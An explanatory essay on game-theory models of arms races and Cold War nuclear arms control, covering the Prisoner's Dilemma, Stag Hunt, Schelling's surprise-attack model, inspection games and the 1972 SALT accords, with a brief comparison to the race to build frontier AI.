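# Competitive races, shared risks and the nuclear arms control of the 1980s and 1990s

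## Why rivals who share a danger still race

In an arms race, rivals build up their weapons in response to what the others have or may soon have. The best-known example was between the United States and the Soviet Union. It began in the late 1940s and gave each country the means to destroy the other. From 1987, the two governments agreed to deep cuts in their nuclear arsenals. Those cuts are an example of arms control, in which rivals limit their weapons by agreement or in return for each other's restraint, with or without reductions. The last treaty that limited the two arsenals expired in February 2026.

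Nuclear war between the superpowers was a collective risk, a danger that falls on everyone and that no actor can remove alone. Climate change is another, and many researchers and officials now add advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In each case, actors have often pressed ahead even though all of them would be safer if everyone held back. Ignorance and ill will explain some of this, but two well-informed governments that both prefer mutual restraint to a race can still end up racing. The simplest explanation comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

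### The arming game

A game in this sense has players, who choose between moves, and payoffs, which are numbers showing how good each outcome is for each player. Here, two states, A and B, each decide whether to build a new weapon or hold back, without knowing the other's decision. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
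| **A arms** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 5 by arming. If B arms, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by arming. Arming is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning that it gives A a better result whatever B does. The same holds for B, so both arm and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had restrained. Mutual arming is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. A state that switched to restraint by itself would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either state could go from 3 to 5 by arming.

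This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, named after a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both kept silent than if both confessed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect alone, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection and S the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone. Only the order of the numbers matters. The payoffs need not be selfish, so a government that arms to protect its allies can face the same dilemma as one that arms for glory. Each state needs to know only its own payoffs, and better intelligence about the rival does not help, because even a state certain of its rival's restraint would arm to get the 5.

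A teaching note, *The Prisoners’ Dilemma and the Problem of Cooperation*, derives this ranking for the superpowers from relative power. A superpower gains an advantage if it alone builds and concedes one if it alone holds back. If both build, the balance is unchanged and both have wasted their money. Officials reasoned this way long before anyone drew the table. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson thought that Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built a line, and that Russia would gain an offensive one if it alone did. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be neither better nor worse off. He concluded in favour of building but, as Jervis points out, never mentioned the fourth possibility, that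 neither side builds.

Inside a country, the two players could sign a contract that a court would enforce. States have no such court above them, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy, so in a single play of this game a bare promise of restraint gives neither state a reason to restrain itself. A change in the payoffs can provide one. Suppose that sanctions, or the loss of an ally, took 3 points from any state that armed alone. The 5 in the table would become a 2, and a state that expected restraint from its rival would do better to restrain itself too. Repeated play can have a similar effect, since a state that arms today may lose points in later rounds as a result.

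### When trust is the obstacle

With that penalty, the game in the table becomes a Stag Hunt, in which mutual cooperation is stable and best for both sides, but each side defects if it expects the other to. The game comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters who all keep their posts will trap a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Jervis used the game to model arms competition, and O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, prints the matrix with 4 as each side's most preferred outcome.

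| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In this game, neither state wants to exploit the other's restraint, because each ranks mutual restraint (4) above arming alone (3). Yet mutual restraint and mutual arming are both equilibria, and which one the states reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B will restrain itself. If we treat the ranks as payoffs, A's expected payoff is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from arming. Restraint is the better choice for A only if *p* exceeds one half.

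That threshold assumes the ranks are evenly spaced, which they may not be in a nuclear rivalry. If being caught disarmed were catastrophic, worth −10 instead of 1, A would need to be more than 92 per cent sure that B would hold back before doing so itself. Jervis regards this fear of exploitation as the strongest driver of the problem. A hunter who will starve without food today may chase the rabbit even when the other hunters are trustworthy, whereas a state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other does.

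A player can easily come to doubt that the other side will cooperate. The other side might misread the situation, lose control of its impulses, or itself doubt some third party, and a player who voices such suspicions gives the rest more reason to defect. O'Neill reports that most game theorists ignored the Stag Hunt or dismissed it as trivial because one of its equilibria suits everybody. Governments apparently still end up at the poor equilibrium.

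Chicken, the third game that writers on arms races commonly use, differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma only in that mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, worse than giving way alone. Each side wants to stand firm while the other yields, so each tries to convince the other that it cannot back down. The philosopher Bertrand Russell compared the arms race to this teenage dare in 1957, and the mathematician Anatol Rapoport gave the game its matrix in 1965. In Jervis's account, a rivalry turns into Chicken once the costs of a breakdown grow high enough. A shared danger, however large, does not guarantee cooperation, because the side that can credibly threaten disaster can use the other's fear to extract concessions.

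The remedy depends on which of these games the rivals are playing. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, reassurance doesn't help because the incentives themselves have to change. The incentives in a Stag Hunt are already good enough, but each side needs assurance that the other will cooperate. Inspection can provide some of that assurance, and so can dividing one large bargain into many small ones, which lets each side see whether the other has kept its part before much is at stake. Threats that might deter a would-be exploiter can do harm in a Stag Hunt, because they lower the other side's estimate of *p*.

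In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, the psychologist S. Plous (1985) questioned whether the Prisoner's Dilemma described the superpowers' arms race and proposed a "Perceptual Dilemma" instead. The evidence came from surveys of the United States Senate and of stand-ins for the Soviet elite, and from declarations by both governments. In a Perceptual Dilemma, both sides most want mutual reductions and most fear disarming alone, but each believes that the other would most like to arm while its rival disarms. Each therefore expects the other to arm, arms in response, and so confirms the other's belief. In *The Nuclear Arms Race*, Plous (1993) accepted that preferences had resembled a Prisoner's Dilemma through much of the Cold War, but argued that the Perceptual Dilemma now fitted better. Part of the evidence was a survey in which Australian and Israeli legislators estimated what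 American and Soviet leaders wanted. Estimates by outsiders and answers from stand-ins are weak evidence of what Soviet leaders privately wanted, and politicians have reason to tell a pollster that they favour disarmament.

Plous suggested responding to a Perceptual Dilemma with a clear, time-limited series of disarmament initiatives. A rival that already prefers mutual reductions to any other outcome has reason to reciprocate once it stops believing that the other side wants to arm alone. In a single-play Prisoner's Dilemma, the same initiatives would only invite exploitation.

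### The security dilemma

States have a reason to mistrust each other that Rousseau's hunters did not. Jervis called attention to the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. Before the First World War, for example, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size threatened every state that had overseas trade or colonies to lose. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, credits modern versions of the idea to John Herz and Herbert Butterfield, who wrote around 1950.

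Leaders who overlook this effect make it worse. If they assume the rival knows their weapons are defensive, they will take any objection as proof of bad intent. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told senators that a nation that felt threatened by the new NATO alliance should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth".

Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on two things. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Defence has it if, for example, a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces with 50 cents of defence. A build-up of $100 then calls for a reply of $50, which calls for at most $25 in return, and the rounds keep shrinking so that the total stays below $200. If each reply has to cost more than the build-up it answers, each round is larger than the last. The balance between attack and defence also matters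 in a crisis, because a state that expects war does better to strike than to wait when the attacker has the advantage.

The other variable is whether offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart. If states can protect themselves with forts and other defences that cannot be used to invade, peaceful states can recognise each other, and an aggressor gives warning when it starts to buy offensive weapons. The distinction is often blurred in practice. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, remarked that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis accepted that many cases cannot be decided but held that some are clear, and he combined the two variables into four situations.

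| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states must behave like aggressors | A security dilemma, but both sides may still manage to be safe |
| **Weapons can be told apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and gives warning | Doubly stable |

Nuclear weapons fit this scheme in an unexpected way, but explaining how requires a few terms. The warhead is the part that explodes, and a delivery vehicle is a missile or bomber that carries nuclear warheads. A first strike is an attack that aims to disarm the enemy at the outset. Retaliation, or a second strike, is a counterattack with whatever forces survive. A counterforce weapon can destroy the other side's nuclear forces before they can be launched.

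No state can reliably defend its cities against a large nuclear attack, so safety rests on deterrence, in which the attacker holds back because it expects retaliation. Jervis concluded that this reverses the usual labels of offensive and defensive. Anything that would let a state escape retaliation counts as offensive, including a shield over its own cities, because the state could then attack without fearing retaliation. Missiles on submarines count as defensive. In 1978 they were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and they are not suited to hunting other submarines, so one side could build more of them without endangering the other's ability to retaliate.

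Land-based missiles were harder to classify, especially once one missile could carry several warheads aimed at separate targets. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one missile in its silo. If every missile carries one warhead, the attacker spends two missiles to destroy one, and a first strike leaves it worse off. If every missile carries ten, one missile can destroy five others and the fifty warheads on them. Two sides that relied on such missiles would be in the top left cell of the table, where each has a reason to fire first and knows that the other does too.

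Scholars dispute how well the security dilemma explains the Cold War. Jervis conceded that conduct alone cannot settle the question, since fear and ambition can lead a state to buy the same weapons. The archives would have to show that both governments were afraid, saw their own policies as defensive and would have welcomed measures to stabilise the status quo. Even then, the answer can depend on how far back one traces their motives. The missiles that Nikita Khrushchev sent to Cuba in 1962 seem defensive at first, but later scholarship indicates that he wanted them partly to put pressure on the American position in West Berlin, which makes the motive offensive. Yet one aim of that pressure was to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands, which makes fear the motive again. Jervis also allowed for a "deep" security dilemma, which reassurance cannot resolve because technology or shifts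 in relative power put safety out of reach, even though both sides would give up expansion in return for it.

Others reject the view that both sides were equally driven by fear. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American policy institute, maintains that the historical record almost always contradicts the charge that the United States drove an arms race. In its view, American programmes since the 1960s were reactions to opponents' weapons and aggressive policies. This disputes who led the race but still has one side reacting to the other. If the institute is right, the two sides had different payoffs: Moscow would have armed whatever Washington did, while Washington might have matched restraint with restraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds that cooperation fails in such a case if each side knows the other's ranking of outcomes, because the willing side foresees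 that its rival will defect and so defects too. Reassuring Moscow would then have been the wrong policy. Jervis had made a related point about the 1930s, when British leaders conciliated an aggressor because they thought Germany was insecure and were anxious not to provoke it.

### More than two players

Many dangers involve more than two actors, and the public goods game shows the difficulty that additional actors create. Each of *n* players holds a sum *E* and may keep it or pay it into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by *m* and divides it equally among all the players, including those who paid nothing. A contribution costs the giver *E* and returns *mE*/*n*, so the giver loses money whenever *m* is smaller than *n*.

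With ten players, $10 each and a multiplier of 3, a player who contributes $10 gets $3 back, while the group gains $20 overall. Everyone ends with $30 if all contribute, compared with $10 if nobody does. Yet each player would prefer to free ride, benefiting from others' contributions while contributing nothing. Restraint has the same structure, because an actor that gives up a dangerous but profitable activity loses all of its profit from it and receives only a small share of the added safety. With a hundred players, the contributor's own return falls to 30 cents. With only two, it rises to $15, which makes contributing profitable.

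According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Geoffrey Brennan and Michael Brooks think that group size is the wrong thing to worry about. They argue that each further contribution usually adds less than the one before, so the temptation to free ride grows as more people contribute, and the last holdouts are the hardest to recruit. In the tragedy of the commons, Garrett Hardin's 1968 parable of herdsmen who ruin a shared pasture, the temptation also grows as others cooperate, but for a different reason. The herdsman who keeps grazing benefits more from the others' restraint than they do. The incentives are different where success requires only a certain number of contributors, because a player whose contribution would decide the outcome has a reason to give.

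Several companies and more than one government are in a race of this kind to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A developer that pauses loses ground to all the others. Developers compete for resources such as compute, the computing power needed to train or run AI models.

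## The first game models of arms control, 1950 to 1968

In 1950 two mathematicians, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, tested the game now called the Prisoner's Dilemma at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force. They wanted to know whether people would choose the equilibrium that John Nash had just defined, so they had two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, play the game 100 times. Later that year Albert Tucker, Nash's doctoral supervisor, added the story of two prisoners that gave the game its name.

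Stanford's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* reproduces the payoffs, which favoured one player but were ranked as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Alchian's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alchian cooperates** | 0.5, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Alchian defects** | 1, −1 | 0, 0.5 |

If both had defected every time, Alchian would have ended with nothing and Williams with 50. Instead, both cooperated in 60 of the 100 plays and both defected in only 14, so Alchian finished with 40 and Williams with 65. According to a much later account by the economist Rosser (2013), Williams tried cooperation first, Alchian was slow to reciprocate, and the arrangement broke down just before the end.

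Nash wrote to Flood that both players should still defect in all 100 plays. In the last play, neither player can be punished later for defecting, so both defect. Both can foresee this in the ninety-ninth play, so they gain nothing by cooperating there, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier play. Nash's argument fits the breakdown near the end but not the 60 cooperative plays.

Those 60 plays came from one pair of colleagues, and other early experiments found much less cooperation. Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, attributed the conflicting results to differences in technique between economists and psychologists. Flood (1958), in *Some Experimental Games*, reported six experiments and suggested changes to bring the theory closer to how people bargain.

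### The fear of surprise attack

By October 1957 the commander of the American bomber force was putting up to a third of his aircraft on fifteen-minute alert, so that they could take off before Soviet bombs destroyed them. Bombers on such alert might also take off by mistake. In a speech in April 1958, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, said that a false radar warning could send American bombers north. If Soviet bombers happened to take off as well, the two fleets would meet over the Arctic and each side would conclude that the other had attacked. Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, discusses this speech alongside the work of Thomas Schelling, an American economist who was in London that spring writing a paper for RAND on the same danger.

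Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960; 1980 edition). It opens with a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may fire because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling wanted to know whether such fears could feed on each other until two rational governments fought a war that neither wanted. According to O'Neill, the resulting model was apparently the first substantial game model published in international strategy.

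Schelling gave peace a value of 1 and simultaneous attack a value of 0. A side that attacks alone gets *h*, and the side it surprises gets −*h*. With *h* at 0.5, his example, the game looks like this:

| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| **A attacks** | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

This is a Stag Hunt, and Schelling assumed that two governments would choose peace if both saw it as the best outcome. He then gave each side a probability *P* of attacking when it should not, through madness, accident or a misreading of its interests. Both sides know these probabilities. If B has decided to wait but may attack anyway, A's expected payoff is (1 − *P*) − *Ph* from waiting and (1 − *P*)*h* from attacking. Waiting is better as long as *P* is less than 1 − *h*, which here is one half.

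Suppose that each side has a 0.2 chance of attacking by mistake. Allowing for mistakes on both sides, each expects 0.64 from a joint decision to wait and 0.4 from a deliberate attack, so the peace holds. If the chance is 0.8 on each side, joint waiting is worth only 0.04 and a deliberate attack 0.1, which turns the Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both attack.

The spiral of fear Schelling was looking for did not appear in this model. If both probabilities are below the limit, each side has only the original risk of a mistake to fear. If either is above it, both sides attack at once. But the limit depends on the gain from striking first. If *h* rose to 0.95, so that a successful surprise attack was almost as good as peace, a 6 per cent chance of a mistaken attack would be enough to make both sides strike.

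A government can therefore gain by weakening its own ability to surprise its enemy. If surprise attacks by either side worked only half the time, the expected gain from one would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, and peace could hold as long as the chance of a mistake stayed below 0.75. Schelling compared the two governments to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the same vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because they cannot do business otherwise. Similarly, a government might pay to improve its enemy's warning system.

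Schelling did get a spiral from a second model, in which each side relies on a radar system that may mistake an attacking bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber. With a given system, a government can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will react to weaker evidence, which raises the chance that it will launch its bombers in response to a false alarm. The other side sees this danger and makes the same adjustment.

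Whether the process settles down depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose each side's probability of attacking rises by half a point for every one-point rise in the other's. A one-point increase by A brings half a point from B, then a quarter from A, an eighth from B, and so on, so A's probability rises by one and a third points in all. If each reacted with 1.2 points instead, every adjustment would be larger than the last. Schelling's condition for a stable balance was that the product of the two rates of reaction be less than 1.

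Even a stable balance can leave both sides worse off than they need be, since each sets its own system without considering the danger that its false alarms create for the other. Both would gain from an agreement to react less quickly. But as Schelling saw, neither can observe the instructions the other has given its radar officers. He thought the two governments might have to change the equipment instead, by paying for more reliable warning systems or building forces less suited to surprise attack.

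### Cooperation between enemies

Schelling took these results as a guide to which weapons the superpowers should want each other to have. He likened a nuclear balance in which either side can destroy the other to a gunfight in a Western, where either man can kill but only the faster one survives. If both men were sure to live long enough to shoot back, neither would gain by drawing first. He called a balance stable if a first strike by either side could not destroy the other's ability to retaliate. Later writers generally use "strategic stability" to mean that neither side has much incentive to strike first or to build more weapons, though they have never agreed on exactly what it requires.

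On this view, measures against surprise attack should protect weapons before people. A defence that gave Chicago an even chance of survival would be discouraging, but one that guaranteed the survival of a good part of the bomber force might be enough to deter an attack. Schelling also accepted that measures that protected American forces could be good for Soviet forces too. He argued that the United States should perhaps not even want to be the only country with undetectable submarines, because a Soviet government that feared for its missiles might fire them early.

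Limiting each side to fewer weapons did not always make them safer. Schelling imagined a treaty that limited missiles. He assumed that each side needed 100 surviving missiles to retaliate, and that each attacking missile had an even chance of destroying its target. Against 200 missiles, an attacker needs about 200, one for each target. Against 400, it must destroy three quarters of them, which takes two shots at each, or 800 missiles. Against 800, it needs three shots at each, or 2,400. A higher limit would therefore make it harder to gain a decisive advantage through breakout, which means exceeding an agreement's limits rapidly, before others can respond. Schelling warned that the calculation was too simple to be a strong argument for arms races. It also leaves out the damage that the larger arsenals would do if deterrence failed.

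In July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower had already tried to reassure Moscow by proposing that the United States and the Soviet Union allow flights over each other's territory, so that each could look for preparations for an attack. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, records that the Soviet government rejected the plan, known as Open Skies, two weeks later. Schelling valued the idea behind it, that a government that doesn't plan to attack has an interest in letting its enemy see that it doesn't.

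Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin turned these ideas into a programme in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They defined arms control as any military cooperation between potential enemies that would make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. Their main concern was the advantage of striking first. Governments could reduce it without waiting for a treaty, by protecting their retaliatory forces and avoiding weapons useful only in a first strike. Schelling had already pointed out in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960) that such a programme need not involve disarmament.

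Jervis recalls in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that anyone who spoke of common interests with the Soviet Union in the late 1950s risked looking "soft on Communism", and that most people treated disarmament and military policy as opposites. Schelling and Halperin held that the two sides had common interests in military policy itself, where conflict seemed sharpest, and that good arms control was part of good defence planning.

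Jervis also notes that early writers on arms control rarely compared the danger of a war that nobody wanted with other ways a war might start. If the main danger is a state that wants to expand, its rivals may deter it better by keeping that state's missiles vulnerable. Schelling's own advice depended on which danger he had in mind. In *The Strategy of Conflict* he also explained how a government could use the risk of accidental war to put pressure on an enemy. A passenger who threatens to drown everyone by sinking the boat is hard to believe, but one who starts rocking it is more convincing. This tactic is a form of Chicken, and it exploits the same lack of control that his proposals on surprise attack were meant to reduce.

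### The inspection game

Most agreements to limit weapons need some form of verification, a way for each party to judge whether the others are complying. The great powers had argued about verification since 1945. According to *Arms Inspection*, one side's slogan was "no more control than there is disarmament" and the other's was the reverse. The argument gained practical importance in 1958, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. The pause lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. McDonnell recounts that doubts about verification troubled the talks throughout. Distant seismographs could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, and a visit to the site might be the only way to find out.

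Game theorists began to study how best to use such visits in the early 1960s. In the simplest version, a host country decides whether to comply or cheat while an inspector decides whether to visit. The host gains *g* if it cheats without a visit, loses *b* if a visit catches it, and gets 0 if it complies. For the inspector, suppose that a visit costs 1, that undetected cheating costs 10, and that a visit that catches the host prevents the damage. With *g* at 1 and *b* at 4, the payoffs are as follows, with the host's first:

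| | Inspector visits | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| **Host complies** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Host cheats** | −4, −1 | 1, −10 |

No pair of fixed choices by the inspector and the host is an equilibrium. If the inspector always visited, the host would comply and the visits would be wasted. If the inspector then stopped visiting, the host would start to cheat. In equilibrium each side chooses its moves at random, with certain probabilities, which game theorists call a mixed strategy.

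Let *q* be the probability of a visit. The host expects (1 − *q*)*g* − *qb* from cheating and 0 from complying. The two are equal when *q* = *g*/(*g* + *b*), which is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. The host would always cheat if visits were rarer than that, and never if they were more frequent. The host's payoffs therefore determine the rate of inspection.

The inspector's losses set the rate of cheating for the same reason. If the host cheats with probability *r*, the inspector loses 10*r* on average by staying away and 1 by visiting. The inspector is willing to mix the two only if these losses are equal, which means *r* is 0.1. A harsher penalty therefore reduces visits but doesn't reduce cheating. If *b* rises from 4 to 9, the inspector needs to visit only 10 per cent of the time, but the host still cheats 10 per cent of the time. Halving the inspector's loss from a visit would cut cheating to 5 per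 cent.

Michael Maschler showed, in papers that O'Neill reviews, that an inspector can do better by making a public commitment before any evidence comes in. Suppose it binds itself to visit 21 per cent of the time. The host would lose by cheating, so it complies, and the inspector's average loss falls from 1 to 0.21. This works only if the host believes the commitment, which it has reason to doubt because the inspector would prefer to cancel its visits once the host is complying.

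Treaty negotiators were discussing a yearly quota of visits, so an inspector would also have to decide when to use them. Suppose there are two suspicious tremors, the inspector has one visit, and the host can cheat at most once, under cover of either tremor. Whatever the host gains, the inspector loses. If the inspector visits the first site and finds nothing, the host can cheat safely at the second tremor. If the inspector saves the visit, it can deter cheating at the second tremor but not at the first. Cheating at the first tremor is worth (1 − *q*) − 4*q* to the host, where *q* is now the chance of a visit there, and waiting is worth *q*. The two are equal when *q* is one sixth, which is also the host's expected gain. With one visit and three tremors, that gain rises to two sevenths, and with four tremors it rises to three eighths.

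In 1963 the talks on a complete test ban stalled over this kind of quota. The United States demanded seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. The effect of either quota depended on how many suspicious events there would be. If 35 tremors a year had remained unexplained, seven visits would have covered one in five, which is the equilibrium rate when the loss from being caught is four times the gain from cheating. Three visits would have covered about one in twelve, which would have been enough only if the loss was nearly eleven times the gain. If better instruments had left only 15 tremors unexplained, three visits would also have covered one in five.

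The United States worried that the Soviet Union would cheat, and the Soviet Union worried that inspectors would spy. O'Neill observes that both therefore had reason to want each inspection to deter violations as much as possible. Several of the papers on how to achieve this appeared in 1963 or later, too late to help the negotiations much. In August 1963 the governments settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but still allowed them underground.

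O'Neill proved that a more thorough inspection system may leave the inspector less certain that a suspicious result means guilt. A host that expects good inspections is less likely to cheat, so a larger share of suspicious results may be false alarms.

### When using information gives it away

Inspectors and negotiators often have secret information, and an opponent can learn it by watching what they do. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, set up in 1961, paid Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and other game theorists to study arms control bargaining. Their papers of 1966 to 1968 founded the theory of repeated games with incomplete information, in which two players play the same game many times but only one of them knows which of several possible games they are playing.

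The basic example can be described as an inspection problem. In each round, a host can commit one of two kinds of violation, X or Y. The inspector has equipment that can detect only one kind, and only the inspector knows which. In each round the inspector points the equipment at X or Y, and the host sees where it pointed. The inspector scores 1 if it catches a violation and 0 otherwise, and its gain is the host's loss. Let *p* be the host's initial probability that the equipment works on X.

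An inspector that always points the equipment at the kind of violation it can detect does well only in the first round. With *p* at one half, the host has to guess in that round, and the inspector catches it half the time. But the host then sees which way the equipment points and commits the other kind of violation from then on, so the inspector scores 0 in every later round.

The inspector could instead behave as if it did not know what its equipment can do. Averaged over the two possibilities, its scores are then:

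| | Host commits X | Host commits Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector points at X** | *p* | 0 |
| **Inspector points at Y** | 0 | 1 − *p* |

If the inspector points at X with probability 1 − *p* and at Y with probability *p*, it scores *p*(1 − *p*) on average whichever violation the host commits. When *p* is one half, the inspector averages one quarter per round and the host learns nothing. An inspector that uses its information openly scores a total of one half however long the game lasts, while one that ignores it scores three quarters after three rounds and gains another quarter in each later round.

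Secrecy is not always the best policy. If the signs are reversed, so that the inspector loses a point wherever it used to gain one, it can avoid any loss by using what it knows, even after the host has worked it out. If it ignored the information, it would lose a quarter of a point per round. In other games the best plan is to reveal part of the information. Aumann and Maschler found a general method for working out how much. They plotted the value of hiding everything against *p* and took the lowest curve that lies on or above it and never bends upward. Where the new curve is higher, the informed player gains by revealing something. In the original inspection example, the curve *p*(1 − *p*) never bends upward, so the inspector should reveal nothing.

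These results had little effect on the study of international politics at the time. O'Neill reports that the work was too technical for political scientists, who took up the approach again only in the late 1980s.

### Did game theory shape nuclear strategy?

Popular writers in the late 1940s suggested that game theory would show governments how to exploit the atomic bomb, and many scholars have since assumed that it shaped nuclear strategy. Lawrence Freedman, author of a standard history of the subject, wrote in 1983 that until the mid-1960s the use of matrices was "the sine qua non of a serious strategist". He also described game theory as the method of formal strategists and Schelling as their leading example.

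O'Neill calls this influence a myth. He checked the works that others had cited as evidence and found that hardly any contained a game model, by which he meant exact assumptions from which the author derives the best strategies of both sides. Some were war games or studies of military tactics, and others only compared diplomacy to poker. Several printed matrices but then assumed a probability for each enemy move and calculated the best reply, which mathematicians had been able to do for centuries. Game theory is meant to work out what the enemy will do from the enemy's own interests.

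Few of the strategists seem to have been mathematicians. A survey published in 1971 found only two among 177 nuclear strategists outside government. Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, estimated in 1965 that his colleagues' reports would fill twenty feet of shelving, and that he could count the pages on game theory on one hand. Even John von Neumann, who helped to found game theory and advised the US government on nuclear weapons, avoided its concepts when he thought about international affairs. O'Neill names a few exceptions, chiefly Schelling, but considers their models elementary and notes that other authors did not take them up for years.

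Schelling agreed. In a 1964 review he called the idea that game theory lay behind strategic thinking "not a bad guess" but a wrong one, and after winning a Nobel prize for game-theory analysis in 2005 he said the award had somewhat perplexed him. Wilson, who interviewed him, traces the idea of stability to Schelling's early career as an economist. In the 1940s Schelling had built models of national income in the tradition of John Maynard Keynes and tested their stability by checking which way two curves crossed on a graph. He used the same test on the warning systems in 1958, after his game of attacking and waiting had failed to produce a spiral. Game theory still had some influence on him, since that game used its tools and he had spent about a hundred hours on a textbook of the subject.

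Amadae (2015) argues in *Deterrence* that game theory had a deeper influence, shaping how strategists thought rather than what they calculated. In Amadae's account, Schelling used the Prisoner's Dilemma to defend mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. But in a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player most wants to exploit the other's restraint. Amadae argues that strategists who accepted this model had no good answer to those who wanted the United States to be able to win a nuclear war, and President Jimmy Carter adopted a war-fighting strategy in 1980.

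This only partly fits Schelling's text. His surprise-attack game starts as a Stag Hunt and becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma only when the risk of a mistaken attack is high. Amadae also traces Carter's decision to the doctrine of James Schlesinger, a defence secretary of the 1970s. A policy can match the logic of a game without anyone having derived it from one. O'Neill's evidence is stronger on the narrower question of whether strategists before 1970 derived their conclusions from game models, which very few did. It is weaker on looser habits of thought, which would leave no equations behind.

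The timing of the main policy ideas also counts against a large role for the models. Albert Wohlstetter, the RAND strategist who did most to promote secure retaliatory forces, had recommended protecting American bombers in 1956, two years before Schelling's paper. Wilson concludes that Wohlstetter and others attached the word "stability" to policies they had already chosen. Once they spoke of stability, they had a reason to care about the safety of Soviet missiles as well as American ones, and American officials took that reasoning into the strategic weapons talks that opened in 1969.

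## Treaties with gaps and the theory of repeated games, 1969 to 1984

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union were due to open in the autumn of 1968, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed them by a year. According to *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia article, American engineers used that year to test a missile carrying several warheads that could each hit a different target, known as multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). The Soviet Union was about five years behind, and when the talks began in November 1969, many American officials wanted to keep that lead.

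### The gap in the 1972 accords

In May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side to two sites for defences against long-range missiles, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one. The treaty had no expiry date and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Jervis's reasoning about defending cities implies that the treaty made both countries safer.

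The other accord, the Interim Agreement, limited offensive missiles for five years by capping their launchers, meaning silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and launch tubes on submarines. The State Department described it as limited in scope and time, pending a more comprehensive treaty. The ceilings below come from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

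| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| **ICBM silos** | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| **Submarine launch tubes in 1972** | 656 | 740 |
| **Most submarine launch tubes allowed** | 710 | 950 |
| **Most modern missile submarines allowed** | 44 | 62 |

To reach the higher number of tubes, a side had to dismantle older launchers.

Satellites could photograph silos, and each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The two sides found it harder to agree on weapons that were harder to count. The American delegation wanted to ban ICBMs on mobile launchers because they were difficult to verify. It did not get the ban and, according to a summary from the Aerospace Corporation (2021), could only declare formally that deploying such missiles would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

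MIRVs were a much larger gap. In April 1970 the American delegation had offered to ban them if the ban covered flight tests and let inspectors visit missile sites. The Soviet delegation had offered to ban their production and deployment but not their testing. The American terms would have stopped Soviet engineers before they had a working MIRV, while the Soviet terms would have let them catch up and left Washington with no reliable way to check what was under a missile's nose cone. Neither government accepted the other's terms, so the accords did not restrict MIRVs.

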